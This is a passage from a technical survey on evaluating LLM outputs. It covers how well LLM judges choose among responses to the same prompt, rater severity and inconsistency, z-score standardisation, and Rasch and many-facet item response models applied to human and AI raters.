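An evaluator can also compare responses to different prompts well but choose badly among responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100 and compared those scores with the dataset's reference scores. The correlation over all responses was 0.47, which many developers would consider acceptable. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both sets of scores reduced the correlation to 0.27.

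The weaker correlation within prompts matters when a developer uses the judge to pick the best response to a prompt. GPT-5 picked the response with the highest reference score 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its picks improved on random choice by 21% as much as perfect selection would have. The overall correlation was higher because differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Both sets of scores tended to be high for the same prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among the responses to one prompt.

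Selecting from a pool of responses to different prompts requires this kind of agreement between the judge and the reference scores, provided that the agreement reflects quality. If both gave lower scores to responses to long prompts, for example, their correlation would rise without either being a better measure of quality. Landesberg uses the reference scores as released and calls them proxies.

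Much of GPT-5's difficulty came from ties. It used only about 20 different scores, so two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it to compare two responses directly raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61% on a set of 7,000 pairs. But in smaller tests with four responses per prompt, comparing every pair led to worse selections than scoring each response separately, for both GPT-5 and a weaker judge.

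The correlation within prompts was also lower than the overall correlation for each of five judges tested on 500 prompts. GPT-5.2, the best of them, had a correlation of 0.70 within prompts and 0.87 overall. The two correlations were closer, at 0.30 and 0.38, on a set of mathematics problems where only 30% of the variance in correctness was between prompts. The mix of prompts in a test therefore affects how much the overall correlation overstates a judge's usefulness within prompts.

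### Learning levels from users' reactions

Ratings are expensive, but chatbot users often reveal what they thought of a response in their next message. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used such messages to train a reward model whose scores should be comparable across prompts. They had a language model sort user reactions from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, into levels from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). After they removed unclear cases, about 186,000 examples remained.

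The training method is ordinal regression, which predicts ordered categories without assuming that the steps between them are equal. For each response, the model estimates the probability that the user's satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. As in regression on ratings, the data determine the level of the scores. But the final formula counts each step as one point, even though the training method doesn't rely on the steps being equal.

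To test comparability, Peng and colleagues used 948 responses from other WildChat conversations. They measured how often a response a user had accepted scored higher than one a user had rejected, usually to a different prompt. WildReward did significantly better than several models trained on pairwise choices. But WildReward had an advantage, because the test data came from the same source as its training data and were labeled in nearly the same way.

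Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide a more independent check. The responses kept from the HelpSteer pool using WildReward's scores had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six other reward models. Centering the scores lowered that average by 0.17 points, a drop also within the range for the other models. Training for comparability gave WildReward no visible advantage with these raters, although a user's satisfaction differs somewhat from a contractor's rating of helpfulness.

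Users' reactions also have offsets unrelated to response quality. Each user reacts only to responses in their own conversations, so a demanding user lowers the apparent quality of responses to the prompts they write. Some requests also invite complaints even when the response is right. Users often objected when a model correctly refused a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels. A smaller version of WildReward preferred the correct refusal in 90% of test cases with those corrections and 29% without them. The labels also don't come only from users, because the labeling model was told it could judge the response for itself when the user's message was unclear.

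A policy trained with WildReward's scores also improved, from an average of 58.1 to 62.6 on six benchmarks. With an older reward model's scores, the average rose to 60.4. But this training used the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to the same prompt, so the gain doesn't show whether scores are comparable across prompts.

### Whether better selection produces a better model

Developers filter data to train better models, but no one has yet shown that the gains in selection lead to better models. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski filtered a training pool once by raw scores and once by centered scores. Only 30% of the responses kept by either filter were kept by both. They then trained a small language model on each set, using pairs of better and worse responses. Two AI judges showed no preference between the resulting models.

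The experiment was too weak to show that the choice of filter doesn't matter. Neither model clearly beat their shared starting model, winning only 50% to 51% of comparisons, so there was little improvement that a better filter could have increased. The judges were also inconsistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two responses, one judge kept the same verdict on at most 27% of prompts and the other on at most 12%.

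## How individual raters use the same scale differently

Developers use human ratings to train and check reward models, but a rating depends on the rater as well as the response. Some raters are strict, some avoid the ends of the scale, and some rate the same response differently when they see it again.

### Severity, range and favorite categories

Suppose five raters agree perfectly about the quality of five responses, which runs from 1 to 5. Their habits could still produce these ratings:

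| Rater's habit | Quality 1 | Quality 2 | Quality 3 | Quality 4 | Quality 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the scale at face value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Uses a narrow range | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prefers the extremes | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Prefers the middle | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

None of the raters scores a worse response above a better one. But every rater except the first gives the same rating to some responses that differ in quality, and no later correction can separate those responses.

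Even trained reviewers can differ widely in how severely they score. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied a company whose reviewers scored 2,611 recordings of an AI system conducting job interviews. On recordings from the same batches, one reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below another's. A recording's batch explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

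The gap also depended on the criterion. It was 1.40 standard deviations for response delays, where reviewers had to decide how long a pause was too long, and close to zero for whether the video froze. Adding one constant to all of the lower-scoring reviewer's ratings would therefore overcorrect some criteria and undercorrect others. This reviewer was also 2.2 percentage points less likely to report a critical failure.

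Average scores can change because the reviewers changed, even when quality did not. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the stricter reviewer joined partway through. The system's average score rose by only 0.13 standard deviations between early May and early August, but after adjusting for who did the scoring, they estimated that the system had improved by 0.48 standard deviations.

Differences in how people use a scale are easier to see when they all rate the same material. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) analyzes such a set of ratings from WMT, an annual conference that runs a machine translation competition. Seventeen raters scored the same 95 English–Japanese translations on a slider from 0 to 100. One never went below 52, while most gave at least some scores under 25. Another gave mostly scores near the two ends of the scale. A third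 put nearly all scores close to 33, 67 or 100, where the slider had tick marks. The most extreme rater's 100 scores all fell between 83 and 87.

### Halo, drift and what the rater has just seen

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences ratings on separate criteria. For example, a response might deserve 5 for clarity and 2 for accuracy, but a rater impressed by the writing gives it 5 and 4. Halo is hard to measure because good responses are often good in several ways, so a high correlation between criteria doesn't prove that one judgment influenced another.

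AI judges may have the same problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI judges of student essays with trained human raters. In the planned comparison, the AI judges' halo was at or above the human range, but the humans and AI judges used different scoring schemes. When both used the same scheme, no AI judge showed more halo than the more susceptible human rater, so the question is still open.

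A rater's use of the scale can also change over time. If a rater gives equally good responses a 3 in the first hour and a 2 in the fourth, early responses have an advantage. Randomizing the order keeps this from consistently favoring one system, but it doesn't make an early 3 mean the same as a late 3. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the gap between the two main reviewers varied from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations across nine batches, more than chance would explain but with no steady trend. The batches span about three months, so they don't show whether ratings drift within a session. Comparing two reviewers also can't detect a drift that both share.

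Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that when many raters work under the same stressful conditions, their scores may drift together. If so, the raters might still agree with each other, and the usual checks on agreement would miss the drift. The paper proposes ways to test this but has no data showing that it happens.

The quality of what a rater has recently seen also influences their scores. A response of quality 3 might get a 4 after a run of terrible responses and a 2 after a run of excellent ones. WMT's organizers have long assumed that raters adjust to the general quality of the translations they see. The earlier comparison of HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 raised the same possibility for pairs of responses rated one after the other.

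Poor translations nearby can also lower a sentence's score, which is the opposite of a contrast effect. Knowles and Lo looked at raters who scored the same sentence twice, once after seeing deliberately damaged translations of the sentences before it. The raters gave it slightly lower scores in the damaged context. However, the damaged sentences came from the same document, so the raters may have reasonably judged that the sentence no longer fit the text around it.

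### When one person gives conflicting ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often raters contradict themselves in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

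Neither figure measures only rater error. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt. In the rest, the responses differed and may have deserved different ratings. The PRISM figure also rises to 54.9% with a larger pool of pairs. The PluriHarms ratings cover just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, they expected people to object more to a request for students' personal details than to one about how a school records grades. The average ratings for these two prompts were 51 and 28, so many raters who made the expected distinction would count as inconsistent.

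The three pairs that differed only in wording are better evidence. On these pairs, 16.7% of raters gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a rephrased version of it 0.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone had rated the same model's identical response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They sorted these into four types:

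| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real view | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
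| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads the response or the task | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference: the rater has a real view, though it may be unsettled | A response agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The sorting depends on the researchers' judgment. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the ratings, but a careless click could produce the same ratings. They also selected only cases with large gaps, so the 44 cases don't show how often raters contradict themselves on identical material.

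The two earlier results, the 13.2-point shift in harm ratings and the 18.6% of majority verdicts that flipped, are based on a different definition of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They measured each rater's inconsistency by dividing the variance of the rater's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than the other half's, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half that amount.

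It's also doubtful that this ratio measures consistency. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 95 looks perfectly consistent because their ratings don't vary within the theme, while one who gives a question about warning signs a 10 and a request for methods a 95 looks inconsistent, even though the distinction is sensible. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who object to whole subjects and people who judge each request separately.

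Ghafouri and colleagues studied the flipped verdicts with a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used 50 as the cutoff for a harmful verdict. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. Some of these flips are probably close calls, where almost any change of raters could change the majority.

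Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better noise model, such as one that estimates a separate reliability for each rater, wouldn't be enough to handle inconsistency, because the four types need different treatments. They say developers should drop a rating from someone with no view, while a rating that depends on wording still contains information about that wording. They add that the errors lean towards leniency and so won't average out, though that claim rests on the doubtful ratio.

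Inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and they vary with content and wording, which suggests that inattention alone doesn't explain them. Age, education, politics and other traits didn't predict which raters would be inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency in advance.

The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add $250 to the cost. This much repetition would be enough to identify the most erratic raters. They say they don't know how common these problems are in commercial training data, or whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

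### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation

The most common correction for differences in scale use is to standardize each rater's scores:

standardized score = (rating − rater's mean rating) / standard deviation of the rater's ratings

The result, called a z-score, is how many standard deviations a rating is above or below that rater's mean. Subtracting the mean removes an offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a scale factor. As *ELQA* (2022) explains, a positive average z-score for a system shows that raters scored its outputs higher than the other outputs they saw, not that the outputs were good.

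WMT has standardized scores this way since 2017, when it made 0–100 ratings its main format. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) applied the same method to experts' scores. Standardizing can change how systems rank, as it did in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025).

Standardization works well when every rater sees responses of similar quality. Suppose instead that Ruth and Omar both take the scale at face value, but Ruth happens to receive better responses:

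| Response | Rater | Latent quality | Rating | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ruth | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| B | Ruth | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | Ruth | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| D | Omar | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| E | Omar | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| F | Omar | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A and F are equally good, and their raw ratings reflect this. After standardization, F is two standard deviations above A and level with C, the best response in the table. If the responses Omar rated had been as good as the ones Ruth rated, and he were two points stricter, the ratings would be the same and standardization would be the right correction. We can't tell the two situations apart from the ratings alone.

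*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) shows how much a single item can change another item's z-score. In a batch with scores of 25, 50, 50 and 75, each 50 has a z-score of 0. Replacing one 50 with a 0 raises the other's z-score to 0.39, and replacing it with a 100 lowers the other's to −0.39. The 0 might be a deliberately damaged translation included as an attention check, and the 100 might be a professional's translation.

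Knowles then tested whether this affects real rankings. She removed the human translations from 46 past WMT evaluations, recalculated the z-scores and checked whether the remaining systems changed rank. They did in 4 of the 21 evaluations where raters scored isolated sentences, and in 18 of the 25 where they scored sentences within documents. Isolated sentences could be mixed so that almost every batch covered all the systems, but batches of documents often covered only some of them. A system could therefore gain by appearing alongside weak competitors.

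Many, but not all, of the changes were swaps between systems of nearly equal quality. In the 2020 English–German evaluation, dividing the human translations' scores by 1.5 made AFRL significantly better than PROMT_NMT, while dividing them by 2 made AFRL significantly worse, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

Standardization also doesn't change the shape of a rater's distribution. Knowles and Lo point out that someone who gives mostly extreme scores will still have mostly extreme scores afterwards. The rater who stayed between 83 and 87 had a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a one-point difference, which may be only six pixels on such a slider, becomes about 1.3 standard deviations.

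Assigning raters carefully can help more than correcting their scores afterwards. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated many small studies from nearly 140,000 professional ratings of translations. They measured how often repeating a study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly. For English–German, this happened roughly twice as often when the same person rated all the systems' translations of a given text as when translations were assigned without restriction. Z-scores often added only a modest further gain, so Riley and colleagues recommend them only weakly. Z-scores helped more when some raters did most of the rating or when raters saw different mixes of systems. Riley and colleagues also acknowledge that a stable ranking could be consistently wrong.

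When raters can't all see the same mix of items, they can all rate one shared set, and each rater's mean and standard deviation on that set can be used to standardize the rest of their scores. The shared set takes up a larger share of the work when each person rates few other items. In the English–Japanese evaluation, the typical rater scored 100 shared items and about 800 others. Knowles warns that raters may behave differently on the shared set if its quality differs from that of their other work. Statistical models can estimate raters' severity without a set that everyone rates, as long as the items they rate overlap enough.

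### What choosing between two responses removes

Asking people which of two responses is better avoids many of these problems. If Omar is strict and subtracts two points from everything, he subtracts them from both responses, so his choice stays the same. A preference for extremes or round numbers has no effect either, since he doesn't pick a number. Even a change in his severity over the day doesn't affect his choice if he judges both responses at about the same time.

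People still differ in decisiveness, or how reliably they choose the response they consider better. We can add this to the Bradley-Terry model as a factor k for each rater:

P(A over B) = σ(k × (quality of A − quality of B))

Suppose A is one point better than B. Ruth, with a k of 2, chooses A 88% of the time, and Omar, with a k of 0.5, chooses it 62% of the time. A reward model trained on an equal mix of their choices would predict about 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.1. If Ruth judged only tax answers and Omar only poems, the same difference in quality would produce a score gap of 2 for the tax answers and 0.5 for the poems.

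A rater can be decisive without using a wide range of ratings. The person whose ratings all fell between 83 and 87 might pick the better translation every time. A high k could come from expertise, care or strong feelings, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

A rater's state can also affect choices if it changes the relative appeal of the two responses. Suppose rested raters prefer a detailed answer to a short one 73% of the time, but tired raters only 27% of the time. If three-quarters of the judgments come from tired raters, the short answer wins about 62% of comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that collecting more judgments under the same conditions wouldn't remove such a bias, because the average has shifted.

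Choices and ratings may not measure the same preference. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 onwards in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher rating. Switching from ratings to pairwise choices can therefore remove differences in scale use but also change what developers measure.

Pairwise choice also doesn't help when raters interpret the question differently, as with "helpful" earlier. Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks for help. Response A explains unemployment benefits, and response B is mainly sympathetic. Ruth looks for information and always chooses A, while Omar looks for emotional support and always chooses B. Their choices split evenly, so a reward model gives the two responses the same score, just as it would if both raters had been indifferent. To tell disagreement from indifference, developers would have to ask raters how they understood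 the question, or compare how groups answer it when they agree about the quality being measured.

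## Estimating rater severity with item response theory

Standardizing each rater's scores is misleading when some raters receive better responses than others. Exam boards have a similar problem when students take different exams, because 60% on a hard exam may show more skill than 70% on an easy one. One solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The same models can estimate the quality of a response and the severity of the person who rated it, as long as different raters judge some of the same responses.

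### From exam questions to ratings

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives a student's chance of answering a question correctly as

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model. A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance, and a student whose ability is 1 higher has a 73% chance. The unit is a logit, because a difference of 1 changes the log-odds by 1.

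A rating scale has more than two outcomes, so the model describes each step up the scale separately:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − threshold k

Here P(k) is the probability of category k, and threshold k is the quality at which categories k and k − 1 are equally likely. On a scale from 1 to 3 with thresholds of −1 and 1, a response of quality 0 gets a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 21%, 58% and 21%. At quality 1, the probabilities are 6%, 47% and 47%. The data determine the spacing of the thresholds, so steps on the scale can represent different amounts of quality.

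### Adding the rater

In the late 1980s John Linacre extended the model to tests that need human judges. A facet is anything that affects the rating, such as the response, the criterion or the rater, and the many-facet Rasch model gives each one its own term:

log(P_nijk / P_nij(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P_nijk | Probability that rater j gives response n category k on item i |
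| θ_n | Latent quality of response n |
| δ_i | Difficulty of item i, a question or criterion on which some responses find it harder to score well |
| α_j | Severity of rater j |
| τ_k | Threshold between categories k − 1 and k |

Suppose a response has quality 1 and the item difficulty and threshold are both zero. A rater with severity 0 chooses the higher of two neighboring categories with probability σ(1), or about 0.73, while a rater with severity 1 chooses it with probability σ(0), or 0.50.

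How much one unit of severity lowers the expected rating depends on the quality of the response. On the three-point scale above, it lowers the expected rating of a response of quality 1 from 2.40 to 2.00. For a response of quality 4, which nearly everyone gives a 3, the drop is only from 2.95 to 2.88. Subtracting a constant from each rater's scores wouldn't account for this difference.

### Why raters must share responses

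To fit the model, a computer program searches for the values that make the recorded ratings most probable. A case with two raters and two categories shows where the information about severity comes from. Suppose Ruth and Omar each accept or reject the same responses, and the item difficulty and threshold are zero. For a response of quality θ,

P(only Ruth accepts) / P(only Omar accepts) = e^(θ − α_Ruth) / e^(θ − α_Omar) = e^(α_Omar − α_Ruth)

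If Ruth and Omar disagreed on 100 responses and Ruth accepted 73 of them, Omar's severity is about 1 logit higher than hers. Response quality cancels out of this comparison.

This comparison is impossible if Ruth and Omar share no responses and no chain of other raters connects them. Adding 1 to Omar's severity and 1 to the quality of everything he rated would leave every probability unchanged. Pairwise training leaves the same kind of free constant for each prompt. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five ratings per response but warns that repetition alone isn't enough. Two teams could each rate their own responses five times and still have no common scale.

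Assigning responses to raters at random is a weaker substitute for having them score the same responses. Each rater's batch then has the same expected quality, but small batches will differ by chance, and the model's severity estimates will include those differences.

Even when all the raters are connected, the model leaves one constant undetermined, which analysts often fix by setting the average severity to zero. A rater's severity is then relative to the other raters, so it can't show whether the whole panel is too strict.

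The amount of data matters too. A school test may have thousands of students, while a study of AI judges may have a dozen. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that standard estimation methods were built for.

### What the additive form assumes

The model subtracts a single severity value from everything a rater judges. If Omar is 1 logit stricter than Ruth about accuracy, the model assumes he is also 1 logit stricter about clarity, whether the response is good or bad. The interview reviewers in Zhang and Esposito's study did not fit this assumption, because they differed greatly over response delays but hardly at all over frozen video.

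The model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that all items separate good responses from bad ones equally well. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) calls these strong assumptions that may be unrealistic.

Analysts check the model's assumptions by comparing each rating with its expected value under the fitted model. A common statistic, the infit mean-square, is about 1 when a rater's ratings vary around their expected values as much as the model predicts. Higher values mean the ratings are noisier than predicted, and lower values mean they are suspiciously regular, as when a rater favors a few categories. The related outfit mean-square is more sensitive to a few very unexpected ratings.

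One response to poor fit is to add a discrimination parameter for each rater, which multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation. It works like the decisiveness factor in the earlier section on pairwise choices. Suppose Ruth's discrimination is 2, Omar's is 0.5, and both have zero severity:

| Quality of response | Ruth gives the higher category | Omar gives the higher category |
|---|---|---|
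| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| −1 | 12% | 38% |

Omar now looks stricter on the good response and more lenient on the bad one, so we can't say which of them is stricter overall. Response quality also no longer cancels out of their disagreements.

For this reason, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, rejected models with discrimination parameters. They follow a tradition that requires the data to fit the model, a requirement that Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) also defend in *Rating the Raters*. If a question or rater fits badly, the researcher rewrites the question or removes the rater instead of adding a parameter. By contrast, Mignemi and colleagues' model lets discrimination vary with both the item and the rater.

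Estimating extra parameters requires more ratings per person, and some datasets have only a few. Removing raters changes whose judgments count. Someone with unusual but coherent values can fit the model as badly as someone who clicks at random, so the Rasch approach is riskier on subjects where people's values differ.

### The Measuring Hate Speech corpus

Kennedy and colleagues used the Rasch approach to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They recruited 11,143 raters in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was disrespectful, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it called for genocide, rather than only whether it was hate speech.

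They first described a scale from supportive speech to calls for genocide and chose example comments for each level. These examples became a reference set that linked the raters. Each rater judged 26 comments, including six from the reference set, and they planned for four raters to judge each of the other comments. In the resulting network of raters and comments, no two points were more than six steps apart.

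The estimated item difficulties matched the intended order. Sentiment had the lowest, at −2.62, followed by respect at −2.26, while violence was at 2.22 and genocide at 3.11. A comment therefore has to be much more hateful before raters agree that it calls for genocide than before they call it negative. All ten items had infit and outfit values between 0.85 and 1.19, within the target range of 0.7 to 1.3. The researchers estimated a reliability of 0.94 for the comments' scores, so estimation error accounts for about 6% of the variation.

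To get the data to fit, Kennedy and colleagues removed raters whose infit was above 1.9 or below 0.37, or who rarely noticed that a comment was about a particular group. These and other checks, such as for people who finished too quickly, removed almost a third of the raters, leaving 7,619. The researchers also merged answer options that raters had trouble telling apart. Even then, the scores didn't clearly separate hostile comments from dehumanizing ones, or calls for violence from calls for genocide.

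In this corpus, higher ratings mean more hateful comments. A "severe" rater is therefore one most people would call tolerant, because they need a more hateful comment than other raters do before giving a high rating.

Kennedy and colleagues argue that agreement between raters is the wrong test of data quality. Raters with different severities should disagree about the same comment, and the model requires only that each rater be consistent. This argument is good when disagreement comes from how people use the answer options. But the model estimates the same severity for someone who avoids "strongly agree" and someone who is less troubled by insults, so adjusting for severity removes moral judgments as well as response habits.

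The project's researchers have described severity both as a bias to eliminate, in the 2020 paper, and as the annotator's perspective, in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). The corpus allows for either reading, because a neural network can take a rater's severity as an input and learn to predict how a rater with that severity would answer. A developer could then predict how a tolerant reader and an easily offended one would each rate a comment, instead of averaging their ratings.

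### Correcting human ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI had released from an early project on training language models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had judged news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria with seven-point scales. The dataset had 6,312 ratings.

This version of the model has separate thresholds for each rater, so it can also detect raters who prefer the middle of the scale. If a rater's thresholds are far apart, the middle categories cover a wider range of quality. One rater stood out as both severe and inclined to use the middle categories.

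Adjusting for the raters changed which source ranked first. T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest average rating of the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages could lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

There are reasons to doubt the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a severe rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each source, so comparisons between sources depend on how they set the free constant in each fit. They couldn't estimate a version that included the source as a facet. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept, and the method still needs a test where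 independent evidence shows which summaries are better.

Another weakness is that many summaries had only one rater. When two people rated the same summary, they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy, although these figures partly reflect how often raters gave the top score.

With one rater per response, the model can at best estimate that rater's severity from other responses that someone else also rated. It can correct for Omar's usual strictness, but not for his misreading of this particular summary. HelpSteer also has one rater per response, so correcting for severity would leave much of the noise in its ratings. If no two raters share any responses, the model can't estimate severity without random assignment or some other assumption.

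### AI judges that agree on order but differ in level

AI judges are easier to link than people, because every judge can score every response. *LLM Judges as Raters*, mentioned earlier, used this design with 12 AI judges and 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and the rest were in English. The author registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data.

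On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human scores on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below them. Their scores for the same essays therefore differ by 219 points on average, and their severities differ by 2.72 logits in the many-facet model. If the lenient judge had a 50% chance of giving the higher of two neighboring marks, the strict judge would have a 6% chance.

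This doesn't show up in the usual measure of a judge's accuracy, its correlation with human scores, because adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change the correlation. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. On the English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the AI judges spanned 15% to 33%.

Versions of the same model can also differ in severity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores drop sharply even if their writing had not changed.

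To correct a judge's offset, researchers can compare its scores with human scores on a sample of essays and subtract the average difference. With 100 human-scored essays, this reduced the judges' typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Scoring the essays again with the same judge wouldn't remove the offset.

One especially strict judge scored 56% of all essays below the pass mark of 600 even though their human scores reached it. The correction lowered this share to 10%. However, it raised the share that passed despite failing human scores from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and contain errors, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

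Severity made less difference to choosing a judge. Adjusting for it moved some judges up or down in a ranking based on how well they agreed with human scores, but every change was small enough to be due to chance. The test could have detected only large changes.

### Changing the judge's instructions

An AI judge may also change how it uses the scale when someone rewords its instructions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven AI judges with four versions of each set of instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They treated each version as if it were a separate rater and used the graded response model:

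P(rating of k or higher) = σ(a × (θ − β_k))

Each of the four versions has its own discrimination a and thresholds β_k, but a response has the same quality θ in all of them. A higher a means that ratings change more sharply with quality. This model describes the probability that a rating reaches at least category k, whereas the Rasch model describes the choice between neighboring categories.

Choi and colleagues measured how much estimated quality varied among responses with the same rating, and checked whether this spread stayed about the same when the wording changed. They also calculated reliability, the share of variation in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error. A judge passed if the spread varied by no more than 10% between wordings and reliability was at least 0.7.

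No judge passed on every criterion. For helpfulness on HelpSteer2, GPT-4o passed, with a spread that varied by 8% and a reliability of 0.84, while the smaller GPT-4o mini failed, with 30% and 0.67. When the judges scored images instead of text, the spread varied by 16% to 132%. More detailed instructions often made text judges more consistent. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one generally raised reliability. For example, GPT-4o's reliability in scoring how natural a dialogue sounded rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

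These tests don't show whether a judge is too strict. The model assumes that each judge's quality estimates are centered on zero. If a judge started scoring every response one point lower, and the scale had room for this, its thresholds would rise and the quality estimates would stay the same. A judge can therefore pass both tests and still be as far from human standards as the strictest essay judge.

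### When severity depends on the response

A single severity correction works only if a judge is equally strict with all responses. On the Portuguese essays, the AI judges gave the weakest fifth 62 points more than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points less. Adding a constant to every score would inflate the weak essays' scores further.

Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. Some essays received the highest human scores partly by luck, so another judge would tend to score them lower even if it used the scale in the same way. The English essays allow a better test because two people scored each one. The study grouped these essays by the first person's scores and compared the AI judges' scores with the second person's. In two of the four sets of essays, the AI judges were still relatively harsher on the better essays. The third set did not show this pattern, and the fourth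 showed the opposite. A single offset may therefore be adequate for some tasks and harmful for others.

Severity can also depend on the group a text discusses or on who wrote it. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add a term for an AI judge's preference for models from its own company. They estimate it at 0.41 logits for GPT-4 on a set of chatbot responses, enough to raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50% to 60%. But a judge may also choose its company's models because they are better, so judges from other companies need to compare the same models to separate the two explanations.

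Mignemi and colleagues let a rater's severity vary from one person being rated to the next. Their model can also represent a rater who is influenced by the quality of the previous person, which would capture the contrast effects discussed earlier. Such models are more realistic than those with a fixed severity for each rater, but they need the same rater to rate the same person several times to distinguish unusual severity toward that person from random error.

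### When one number has to cover several qualities

The many-facet model estimates a single quality for each response, even when raters judge several criteria. In its simplest form, with the same raters and thresholds for all criteria, the ratings affect this estimate only through their total. A response rated 5 for accuracy and 1 for clarity gets the same estimate as one rated 1 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, and adjusting for severity can't restore the difference.

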